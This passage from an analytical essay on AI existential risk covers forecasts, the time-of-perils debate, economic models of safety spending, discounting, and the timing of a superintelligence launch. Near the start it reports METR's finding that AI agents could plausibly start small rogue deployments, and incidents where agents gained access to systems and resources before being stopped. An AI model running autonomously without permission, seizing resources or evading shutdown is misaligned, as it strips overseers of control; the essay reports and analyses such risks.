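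Even a highly informative question might not bring a sceptic close to the concerned group. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% would raise it to 3.4% after a positive answer and lower it to 0.4% after a negative one.

The closest published evidence on the test is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment". This is a group of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The report concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against efforts to stop them.

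That falls short of the 2030 test mainly on the requirement to avoid shutdown. METR expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months, and the summer's incidents followed soon after. In those incidents, too, agents gained access to systems and resources, but people eventually stopped them. Evaluators have about three years left to find a more serious case.

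What evaluators find will depend partly on what companies let them see. Companies in METR's pilot could withdraw without public notice until they approved the use of their information, and METR admits that the need for good working relationships influenced some of its decisions. If no evaluator reports the abilities by 2030, the concerned group should be less reassured than it expected to be in 2023, because some evidence may have stayed private.

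A positive finding would not show how long the final step takes either. An AI system that can survive on stolen computers for a month has avoided shutdown, but it does not yet control a government or an economy. This may be why the sceptics' most informative questions also covered the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking, while the concerned group's were mostly about alignment research. Neither group expected many of the common measures of AI progress, or AI's near-term economic effects, to change its estimates much.

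## Whether the danger falls once advanced AI is established

If people build AI far more capable than themselves and keep control of it, the danger might be over, or every later generation might face it again. Which of these happens matters little for the chance of catastrophe within 100 years, but it largely determines how much higher the chance is with no time limit.

### The condition for lasting survival

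If the annual risk never falls below some fixed level, even one in a million, catastrophe is certain in the end. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) states that humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if the annual risks of all future years add up to a finite total. The annual risk therefore has to fall towards zero fast enough to keep that total finite. A risk that falls to half its first-year level in the second year, a third in the third and so on falls too slowly, as an earlier example showed. If a 0.5% risk instead falls to a quarter of its first-year level in the second year, a ninth in the third and so on, the chance of catastrophe over all time is only 0.8%.

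*What is existential security* quotes an example from Ord. At a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If the risk starts at 1% but falls by a tenth each century, humanity has a more than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. The table adds a 10% risk in the next 100 years and compares what could follow it.

| Risk after the first 100 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Within 10,000 years | Ever |
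|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1% in the next century, then falling by a tenth each century | 10% | 15% | 19% | 19% |
| 1% in every century | 10% | 18% | 67% | 100% |

The two paths with continuing risk look almost the same after 1,000 years, so even a good thousand-year forecast would be little help in estimating the risk with no time limit.

"Forever" may be too strict a standard, since the stars will eventually die. *What is existential security* points out that if humanity can last at most a trillion years, a constant annual risk of 1 in 100 trillion would add up to only about 1%. But at a constant risk of one in a million per year, humanity would have almost no chance of lasting even 10 million years.

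Later years also add nothing to the total probability if AI has already taken control for good. Someone who gives a 90% chance of this happening within 100 years can add at most 10 percentage points for all later years, even if they think any survivors would still be in great danger. A small gap between the 100-year and no-limit answers can therefore come from pessimism about the next 100 years or optimism about the time after that.

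### The time of perils

The idea that humanity is in a temporary period of danger is older than most of the current debate about AI. In 1994 the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined civilisations on many planets acquiring the power to destroy themselves, with some setting limits and "safely pass[ing] through the time of perils" while others perish. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that humanity would survive its "most dangerous and decisive period" if people acted wisely over the next few centuries. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, quotes both and notes that Parfit mostly asserted the claim without arguing for it. Ord argues for it in *The Precipice* on the grounds that humanity's power has grown much faster than its wisdom and that this gap is unsustainable.

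The time of perils hypothesis holds that the risk is unusually high now, that people can bring it down, and that it will then stay low.

If estimates like Ord's are even roughly right, the evidence that risk has risen is fairly good. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the annual risk from natural dangers is below 1 in 870,000, based on how long humanity and other mammals have survived. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for the next 100 years is equivalent to about 1 in 550 a year, at least 1,500 times as high.

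It is much harder to show that the risk will fall and stay low. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the usual reason for believing the present is dangerous is also a reason to doubt that the risk will fall. If risk is high because people have invented destructive technologies, the far more powerful technologies of the future should make it higher still. Those who expect the risk to fall need a reason to think people's ability to manage these technologies will catch up with the technologies' power.

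AI might cause the danger to fall without making humanity any wiser. MacAskill distinguishes the time of perils from what he calls the Value Lock-In view, which he associates with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and with Yudkowsky. On this view, AI will indefinitely preserve either its controllers' values or its own, so the first transition to superintelligence determines which values last.

### How advanced AI might end the danger

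The researcher Carl Shulman thinks existential risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. EA Forum's *Time of perils* lists his reasons, which include AI that blocks hostile AI, better defences against disease, settlements in space and treaties that AI enforces.

The simplest argument that the danger falls is that people have to solve alignment only once. A reader of Thorstad's forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) called AI a one-off risk, because if the first superhuman AI doesn't wipe humanity out, its head start lets it protect people from later systems. Software is also easy to copy, so one trustworthy system could become millions that protect people.

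Thorstad does not try to refute this argument in his paper, because AI raises too many questions to cover there. He told readers of the post that his criticism of the other arguments makes it more important to get the AI argument right. Another reader objected to the AI argument, saying that an AI that doesn't kill everyone immediately might still fail to keep human values for several million years, or to coordinate with space-colony AIs that have different values.

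The head start is also less secure than it seems, because the first system has to improve itself or build successors to stay ahead. Copying an aligned system doesn't guarantee that a more capable one will share its goals. Christiano's estimate of takeover risk includes these later systems.

AI could also help people defend against other dangers. Shulman, for example, expects cheap detection, physical barriers and sterilisation to protect civilisation from engineered diseases. But Thorstad worries that safety technology in general can create new risks. A machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it, and Ord thinks research on such machines would be a bad idea. Similarly, a system able to stop any hostile AI could probably take control itself.

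Settlements beyond Earth would protect humanity from disasters that strike a single planet. Thorstad accepts that they would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total risk from natural causes at only about 1 in 10,000 over the next 100 years. Thorstad doubts that a machine in control of all life on Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". The distances between stars might give people years of warning, but it will be millennia before they have settled many star systems.

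One reader replied that the number of colonies could double every century, after which only a disaster aimed at all of them could end humanity. This reader agreed that colonies would offer little protection from the first superhuman AI, but thought they would greatly reduce the dangers that remained afterwards. Another thought settlement might increase the danger, because sending weapons across such distances is probably easier than building trust. Colonies therefore seem much more useful against accidents than against a hostile AI.

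The last hope is that better institutions might reduce the risk. Ord thinks humanity could acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity, as a person does while growing up. Thorstad finds this short on detail and tests it with arithmetic. A world government would have only 20 times as many people to protect as a country with 5% of the world's population, and so at most 20 times the reason to reduce the risk. Even if the risk also fell by a factor of 20, from 20% to 1% per century, humanity would last only about 10,000 more years on average. He adds that voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

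Shulman answers that AI police systems could enforce the same treaties for billions of years, whatever each generation of voters wanted. This would solve the problem of patience, but if people can switch the system off, some future generation may do so, and the danger would return. If nobody can, humanity has permanently given up part of its control over its future. Losing that control to a system that only prevented wars would hardly be comparable to extinction, but losing it to one that decided which social changes to allow might be. Two forecasters could therefore expect the same world and disagree about whether it was safe or a case of severe disempowerment.

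### Whether a lasting fall is plausible

Thorstad also argues that the hypothesis describes an unusual pattern, in which the risk was moderate, has recently risen, and will soon drop to almost nothing and stay there forever. He thinks people should give this pattern a probability below one in a million unless they have a specific argument for it.

A reader objected that lasting high risk would be just as unusual. A person with a dangerous infection usually recovers or dies, and hardly anyone keeps facing a one-in-five chance of death period after period. Others replied that risks can rise and fall repeatedly, or jump once and stay high. The first reader accepted that overlooking repeated rises was a serious mistake but still thought one in a million was far too low. General patterns seem too weak to settle the question, and the answer depends mostly on the arguments about AI.

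Those arguments affect the chance of catastrophe over all time even if they are uncertain. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI creates a permanently safe world and a 50% chance that the risk stays at 10% per century. The average risk in the next century is 5%. If humanity survives for 1,000 years, that is evidence that the world is safe, and the average risk for the following century falls to 2.6%. After 5,000 years it is about 0.05%. Measured from the start, the chance of catastrophe over all time is 50%, because catastrophe is eventually certain in the dangerous world and impossible in the safe one.

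In this example, the risk with no time limit is the chance that the safe world never comes about. Shulman puts the chance of reaching such a stable state above 50%. His view therefore implies a large chance of lasting survival, even though he can't rule out a world in which the danger continues.

### Dangers that could continue

Even if the first transition to advanced AI is safe, others might follow. If each new generation of AI carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about 10% over ten generations and 63% over a hundred. In that case, the number of generations matters more than the number of years between them. Aligned AI could make each new generation safer by helping to test it, but people might understand less and less of the testing.

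Ord suggests that technology could reach a ceiling beyond which there is nothing dangerous left to invent. Nobody knows how high that ceiling is. Nielsen (2024) calls handling powerful technology safely "a fundamental recurring challenge" that also arises in fields such as genetic engineering and nanotechnology. AI could speed up many inventions in these fields, so a world that had solved alignment might still face a series of dangers that AI helped to create.

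Obedient AI does not prevent misuse either, because it would also help an owner who wanted to seize power. Rival countries could each have such a system, and each might weaken its safeguards for fear of falling behind. For the risk to fall close to zero, people would have to solve these political problems as well as the technical one, or hand them to an AI they could not overrule.

The values of AI systems could also drift. A system that learns from new situations changes, unlike an exact copy, and a small error might survive many updates. Engineers could reduce this danger by having older versions check newer ones. One of Thorstad's readers thought people could eventually form institutions that correct their own errors just as reliably without AI, though this is far out of reach today.

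Thorstad worries that risk will fall temporarily and then rise again. Even occasional periods of risk make catastrophe almost certain over a long enough period. If nine centuries out of ten are safe and the tenth carries a 5% risk, the chance of catastrophe is 5% within 1,000 years, 40% within 10,000 and more than 99% within 100,000. A few safe centuries after the arrival of superintelligence would be encouraging but would not rule out this pattern.

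### Whether richer societies will buy safety

Economists have suggested that pollution rises as poor countries industrialise and falls once they are rich enough to care more about clean air than about extra goods. In 2020 Aschenbrenner applied the idea to existential risk, and Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 model makes the annual risk depend on technology and on how much a society gives up for safety:

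annual risk = constant × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, which determines how much the society could consume, and x is the share of this that it consumes. It gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning a profitable but dangerous technology. The exponent α measures how strongly technology raises the risk, and β measures how strongly the risk falls when the society cuts consumption.

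A planner chooses x to maximise people's welfare over time, giving less weight to later years. At first people are poor and value extra consumption highly, so the planner gives up no consumption and the risk rises with technology. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption and the risk eventually falls.

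In the main simulation, which starts in 1949, the annual risk is about 0.1% today and starts to fall around 2049. The chance of surviving forever, counted from 2024, is about 65%. By a rough calculation from the model's parameters, the chance of catastrophe is about 14% in the first 100 years and 35% over all time. About three-fifths of the risk comes after the first century because the annual risk falls by only about half a percent a year after its peak. By 2124 the society is giving up roughly 60% of what it could consume.

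These figures are illustrative and cover every human-caused existential catastrophe, not only those from AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose α and β partly to make the rise and fall easy to see.

Survival in the model depends on two conditions. First, β must be greater than α, so that a society can lower the risk by holding its consumption constant and spending all of its additional wealth on safety. Second, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, must be greater than 1. Welfare then approaches a ceiling however rich people become.

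| Case | Annual risk in the long run | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|
| β above α, γ above 1 | Falls by a steady percentage each year | Above zero |
| β above α, γ equal to 1 | Falls in proportion to 1 divided by time | Zero |
| β above α, γ below 1 | Settles at a constant level | Zero |
| β equal to or below α | Cannot keep falling unless consumption falls towards zero | Zero |

When γ is 1 or less, welfare can grow without limit, so the planner keeps accepting too much risk in return for more consumption. Standard economic estimates put γ above 1, which supports that part of the argument. It is much less clear whether β is greater than α for AI. If each advance makes AI harder to control by more than the extra wealth spent on safety can offset, getting richer won't help.

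Thorstad objected to an earlier version of the model because it treated consumption as the source of danger, whereas people who worry about AI mainly fear the technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that the current model avoids this criticism, and in it technology can raise the risk directly. But the model still assumes that a planner makes the best choices, an assumption Thorstad also doubted. Safety benefits every country, so each has a reason to let others pay for it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reduce or reverse their result.

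The model also assumes that the danger comes from technologies that already exist. Halting progress would then keep the annual risk constant and eventually make catastrophe certain, while faster growth would bring the safer period sooner. In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero. But danger can also come from developing something new, and their example is building an AI whose effects are unknown but immediate. For dangers of this kind, a complete halt is safest, and faster progress can raise or lower the total risk.

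Shulman's criticism applies whichever kind of danger AI poses. Discussing *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, he argued that fear of being conquered can push countries to develop dangerous technology however rich they are. A rich country may refuse to slow its AI research while a rival continues, even if it cares little about consuming more. Wealth would make a slowdown easier to afford, but rivals would still need a way to check that each was keeping to it.

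## How discounting and the choice of period change what the numbers imply

The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model discounts the future, giving less weight to later years when choosing how much to spend on safety. Discounting changes how much a future harm counts in a decision, but not its probability.

Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in 2100. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a harm 74 years away counts for about 11% as much as the same harm today. A government using that rate would treat the risk like a 1.1% chance of an immediate catastrophe, although its forecast would still be 10%. Someone who calls AI risk a low priority may therefore think catastrophe is unlikely, or may think it likely but give little weight to the distant future.

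### What goes into a discount rate

Economists usually start from a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

discount rate = δ + η × g

Here δ is pure time preference, the part of the discount rate that gives later welfare less weight only because it comes later, and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. Like γ in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Doubling a person's consumption halves the welfare they get from an extra dollar if η is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η is 2. With a δ of 1%, an η of 1.5 and growth of 2%, the discount rate is 4%.

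The growth part of the formula applies to money. People in 2150 may be rich enough to gain little from an extra dollar, but that doesn't make their deaths less bad. If a harm is measured in lives or welfare, only the pure time preference part applies. Growth can also be negative. If consumption shrank by 2% a year after a collapse, the formula would give a rate of −2%, and a dollar stored for the survivors would count for more than a dollar spent now.

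Some people discount future benefits because humanity may go extinct before anyone can enjoy them. At an annual extinction risk of 0.1%, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving the next 100 years, so a benefit 100 years from now is worth about 90% of what it would be if survival were certain. The economist Nicholas Stern used this 0.1% in his 2006 review of climate change for the British government, and did not discount future welfare for any other reason. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's view that Stern's figure is at least ten times too high.

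The 12% that the sceptical group in the 2023 study gave for 2100 to 2200 already allows for the chance that an earlier harm comes first. Discounting it for extinction risk would count that chance twice and make the figure too small. A government deciding whether to reduce extinction risk also can't treat that risk as a fixed part of the discount rate, because its decision would change the risk.

### Whether later welfare should count for less

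In 1928 Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to give later enjoyments less weight than earlier ones. He had been less strict in a 1925 talk, where he said that the world will one day cool and everything will die, but that "its present value at compound discount is almost nothing".

The economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit argued against pure time preference in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). They asked readers to imagine dying of cancer at 21 because Cleopatra had wanted an extra helping of dessert. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one death 2,000 years ago would outweigh 400 million deaths today. Cowen and Parfit thought each of the usual reasons for discounting should be considered separately. Uncertainty lowers the probability of a harm, and growth makes later people richer, but neither makes a death itself less bad because it comes later. People may owe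 more to their own children than to strangers in the year 3000, but that doesn't entitle them to do those strangers serious harm.

William Nordhaus, an economist known for his models of climate change, defended higher rates because he argued that they should fit how people actually save and invest. In 2007 he used a pure time preference of 1.5% and an η of 2, which with growth of 2% gives a rate of 5.5%. Stern's assumptions gave about 1.4%. Preventing $100 of damage a century from now is worth up to $25 today at Stern's rate and up to 47 cents at Nordhaus's.

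Nordhaus's argument is strong for ordinary projects. If investments earn 5.5%, a government that chooses a project earning 1.4% leaves future generations poorer than if it had invested the money for them. The argument is much weaker for extinction, because no investment can compensate people who never exist. The argument could still favour investing money now and spending it on safety later.

Doing without pure time preference is awkward too, because if the future could hold vastly more people than the present, even a slightly better chance of reaching it could justify enormous sacrifices now. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley conclude that democratic governments cannot base their policy on this reasoning, but they argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

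### Rates that fall over time

The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that uncertainty about the right discount rate is a reason to use lower rates for more distant years. Suppose 1% and 5% seem equally plausible. A harm 100 years away then has either 37% or 0.8% of the weight of the same harm today, and the average, 19%, corresponds to a constant rate of 1.7%. For a harm 300 years away, the equivalent rate is 1.2%. It falls because the 5% rate gives distant harms almost no weight, so nearly all of the average comes from the 1% rate.

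*Extinction risk and longtermism* applies the same reasoning to Stern's and Ng's estimates of annual extinction risk, which are 0.1% and 0.01%. If the two are equally credible, the average chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18%. This corresponds to a constant annual risk of 0.017%, much closer to Ng's estimate than to Stern's.

In the 2022 edition of its Green Book, a guide to judging public spending, the British Treasury uses a discount rate of 3.5% for the first 30 years, falling in steps to 1% after 300 years. The initial 3.5% consists of 0.5% for pure time preference, 1% for catastrophic risk and 2% for growth. The catastrophic-risk part covers any event that would wipe out or radically change a project's returns, so it isn't an estimate of extinction risk. The rate for effects on health and life starts at 1.5%, because the growth part doesn't apply to them.

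A 2023 revision of the US federal guidance on regulation lowered the main discount rate to 2%. President Trump revoked the revision in January 2025 and restored the 2003 guidance, under which agencies calculate costs and benefits at both 3% and 7%. The 2003 guidance also lets agencies test a lower rate for effects on future generations.

### The 2023 forecasts at different rates

The 2023 study's medians for the six AI-related harms show how much the discount rate can matter. For 2023–2100, 2100–2200 and 2200–3023, they were 35%, 3% and 1% in the concerned group and 7.6%, 12% and 20% in the sceptical group. In the table, every harm counts as equally large and falls at the midpoint of its period, which is 38.5, 127 or 588.5 years after 2023. Each total is the sum of a group's percentages, each multiplied by the weight for its midpoint year.

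| Weighting | Concerned | Sceptical | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 39 | 39.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.1% a year | 36.9 | 29.0 | 1.3 |
| 1% a year | 24.7 | 8.6 | 2.9 |
| 3% a year | 11.3 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| British falling rates, from 3.5% | 9.8 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 7% a year | 2.6 | 0.6 | 4.6 |

Without discounting, the concerned group and the sceptics have almost the same total. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the concerned group's total is nearly three times the sceptics', and at 3% it is more than four times. Half of the sceptics' undiscounted total comes from the period after 2200, but at a 1% rate less than 1% does. Two people who agree on the total over the next thousand years can therefore disagree about how much to spend now.

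Spreading each harm evenly over its period, instead of assuming it falls at the midpoint, gives totals of about 14 and 3.4 at a 3% rate and hardly changes the ratio. The assumption that all the harms are equally large is more doubtful, since extinction makes up much of the concerned group's risk and low well-being makes up most of the sceptics' risk this century. Even without discounting, timing can affect the size of a harm. If humanity would otherwise last until 3023, extinction in 2061 would shorten its existence by more than twice as many years as extinction in 2611.

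Even a low total probability may justify action. One sceptic told Rosenberg and colleagues that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying is 1% or 25%, because both are far too high.

### What a cut-off date does

A cut-off date is an extreme form of discounting, with a rate of zero up to the date and an infinite rate after it. A government that considers only the risk by 2100 gives full weight to a catastrophe in December 2100 and none to one a month later. The totals for the two groups are then 35 and 7.6, the same ratio as at a 7% discount rate. With a cut-off of 2200, they are 38 and 19.6.

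Cut-offs can also make delaying a catastrophe look like preventing it. Suppose a restriction on AI would postpone a catastrophe from 2099 to 2101. The catastrophe would no longer count towards the risk before 2100. If harms were instead discounted at 1% a year, with no cut-off, the delay would reduce the weight of the harm by only about 2%.

A constant discount rate of 1% a year gives all future years together about as much weight as 100 undiscounted years, and a 3% rate gives them about as much as 34. A 1% rate therefore resembles a 100-year limit in total weight but spreads that weight differently. At 1%, a harm 50 years away counts for 61% as much as the same harm today, and one 150 years away counts for 22%. A 100-year limit would count the first harm in full and exclude the second.

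Forecasters often have a good reason to stop at 2100, since they know so little about what comes afterwards. But a government that uses the forecast without considering later years gives harms in those years no weight, perhaps unintentionally, when those harms are only uncertain.

### Reducing this century's risk

Some people argue for preventing extinction by multiplying a small reduction in risk by the enormous number of people who might live later. Bostrom, for example, assumed in 2013 that Earth could support 10 million billion lives over the next billion years. Lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one-millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives.

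Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that this reduction is much larger than it looks, because it has to apply to the cumulative risk over ten million centuries. If the risk per century is constant, it must be below about two in a million for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long. That is roughly 100,000 times lower than the 15–20% that many people worried about existential risk give for this century. People alive today may be able to lower the risk over the next century or two, but they have far less influence on the risk a million years from now.

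*High risk, low reward* uses a simple model to calculate the benefit of reducing only this century's risk. Every century carries the same risk r, and each century that humanity survives has value v. If r is 20%, surviving this century brings an expected value of v/r, or five centuries' worth, counting this one. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it by 10 percentage points, so the expected gain is 10% of five centuries' worth of value, or half a century's worth.

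If r is only 2%, halving it this century raises the chance of survival by one percentage point, but surviving is worth 50 centuries, so the benefit is again half a century. Removing this century's risk is worth one century at most. In this model, a given proportional reduction is no more valuable when the estimated risk is higher, because the expected future is also shorter.

Even a reduction that lasts forever is worth little if the remaining risk is high. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in every century is worth about 0.56 centuries, while cutting it by nine tenths is worth 45.

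The results are very different if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% per century for this century and the next, and 0.1% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth only 0.4 centuries. Bostrom's reasoning is therefore much stronger if the dangerous period will be short, because a small reduction in risk now could then help humanity reach a safe one.

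Work on preventing one kind of catastrophe is also less valuable when other dangers remain. Thorstad demonstrates this with a 2017 proposal by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie to spend $250 billion on preventing biological catastrophes. In one version of their calculation, each year of life saved costs between 13 cents and $5. Adding a 20% total risk per century raises the cost to between $50 and $200, and counting only the reduction in this century's risk raises it to between $250 and $1,000. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100. The same correction applies to AI, since preventing an AI catastrophe saves fewer future lives if something else is likely to end humanity soon afterwards.

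Continuing risk therefore works like a discount rate. A risk of 20% per century lowers the expected value of later years by about 0.22% a year, even without pure time preference, which means caring less about people because they live later. Thorstad suggests that critics of longtermism, the view that the best actions are those that most benefit the far future, could rely on this risk instead of pure time preference.

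### How much to spend for people alive now

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones leaves future generations out of his main calculation. He starts from the roughly $10 million US government agencies are willing to spend to save one life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. For comparison, the United States lost about 4% of a year's output while limiting deaths from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

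In his model, AI has a single chance of killing everyone at the end of a set number of years, and society can spend money until then to lower that chance. The main version assumes a 1% risk ten years away. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

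| Change to the main version | Best yearly spending, share of output |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Risk arrives in 5 years | 16.9% |
| Risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

The effect of spending is largely guesswork, so Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, but in a third of the runs it was zero, mostly because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

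Jones uses a discount rate of about 1% a year throughout. By a rough calculation from his equations, a 3% rate would lower the main result from 15.8% to 13.7%, and a 7% rate would lower it to 9.6%, with the value of a life held fixed. Discounting has little effect here because the danger is only ten years away.

Counting only people alive now matters much more when the danger is distant. The person in Jones's model is 40 and expects to live another 40 years. Under the same assumptions, the best level of spending falls to zero once the risk is about 38 years away, because that person expects to die soon after. The model can therefore support large spending if dangerous AI is expected in the 2030s, but none if it is expected after 2100. A sceptic who expects the later date could justify spending only by counting future people, and the discount rate would then matter a great deal. At 1% a year,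 a harm 100 years away counts for 37% as much as the same harm today, and at 3% it counts for only 5%.

### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that counting only existing people can also favour taking risks. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since everyone alive will eventually die without it. His calculation assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left, but could expect about 1,400 if superintelligence succeeds and cures ageing. Launching it immediately would then increase their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

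The highest acceptable risk in a choice between launching now and never launching depends heavily on the discount rate. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years today, and the 40 years are worth about 18. By Bostrom's formulas, this lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% without discounting to 44%.

Waiting is a third option if safety research lowers the risk over time. The next table gives the delays that are best for existing people, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

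| Risk if launched today | Yearly reduction in that risk | Best delay, no discounting | Best delay, 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 76 years |
| 50% | None | None | Never launch |

Discounting lengthens every delay because it reduces the value of the extra centuries of life but barely reduces the weight given to the risk of dying soon. The effect can reverse if superintelligence also makes life much better, because impatient people then want the improvement sooner. At the 3% rate, the best policy in the third row is to launch immediately even if life becomes only twice as good.

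The best launch date depends even more on whose lives count. In the model, about 2.5% of existing people die each year while they wait. In the first row, they do best by launching after eight months, with a 19% chance of catastrophe. Someone who cares about humanity's survival would compare the AI risk with the risk that something else destroys humanity in the meantime, perhaps 0.1% a year. In a similar calculation without discounting, humanity is most likely to survive if the launch comes after about 29 years, when the AI risk has fallen below 1%. In 2003 Bostrom himself concluded that very long delays can be worthwhile if future generations count and the delays reduce existential risk.

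In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not endorse the existing-people view "all-things-considered", but that it might form part of a more plausible one. Several readers objected that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Many want humanity to continue, for example, and governments plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on such projects. Both points seem right, which suggests giving future people some weight, but less than present people.

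In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy, but he suggests moving quickly towards AI that is ready to launch, then perhaps pausing briefly before using it widely.

### Whether distant risk can wait

If most of the danger comes after 2100, the work could arguably be left to later generations, who will probably be richer and know more about the technology. At a 3% return, $1 billion invested in 2023 would grow to almost $10 billion by 2100. At a 3% discount rate, postponing a safety measure for 30 years therefore saves money unless the measure becomes more than 2.4 times as expensive. At 1%, the threshold is about 1.35 times.

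Some measures could easily become that much more expensive. A rule that people must be able to take over from AI systems would be fairly cheap to adopt before hospitals and courts depend on those systems, but adopting it later might require rebuilding whole institutions. International agreements may also be easier to reach before any country has a large lead. Some mistakes might be permanent, in which case later spending could not correct them.

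Other work achieves more if it is done later. Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive just after the first systems ready for launch are built, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help with their work. He adds that pausing too early may achieve little and make people less willing to accept another pause when it matters. This is a reason to delay some research and restrictions, but governments would still need to prepare early so that they can pause at the right time. People also lose less from a delay if the economy can keep growing without advanced AI. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, which extends an earlier model by Jones, finds that allowing for such growth weakens the case for accepting high risks from AI.

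Waiting is also risky because the danger could come early. Even at the sceptics' annual risk of about 0.1% for this century, there is about a 3% chance that one of the harms happens during a 30-year delay, before the money saved could help prevent it.

Jones's results suggest that when a danger is further away, society should still start preparing immediately, but spend less each year and more in total. If the risk is 20 years away instead of 10, the best yearly spending falls from 15.8% of output to 10.2%. Society would spend this for twice as long, so the total rises from about 1.6 years' output to about 2.
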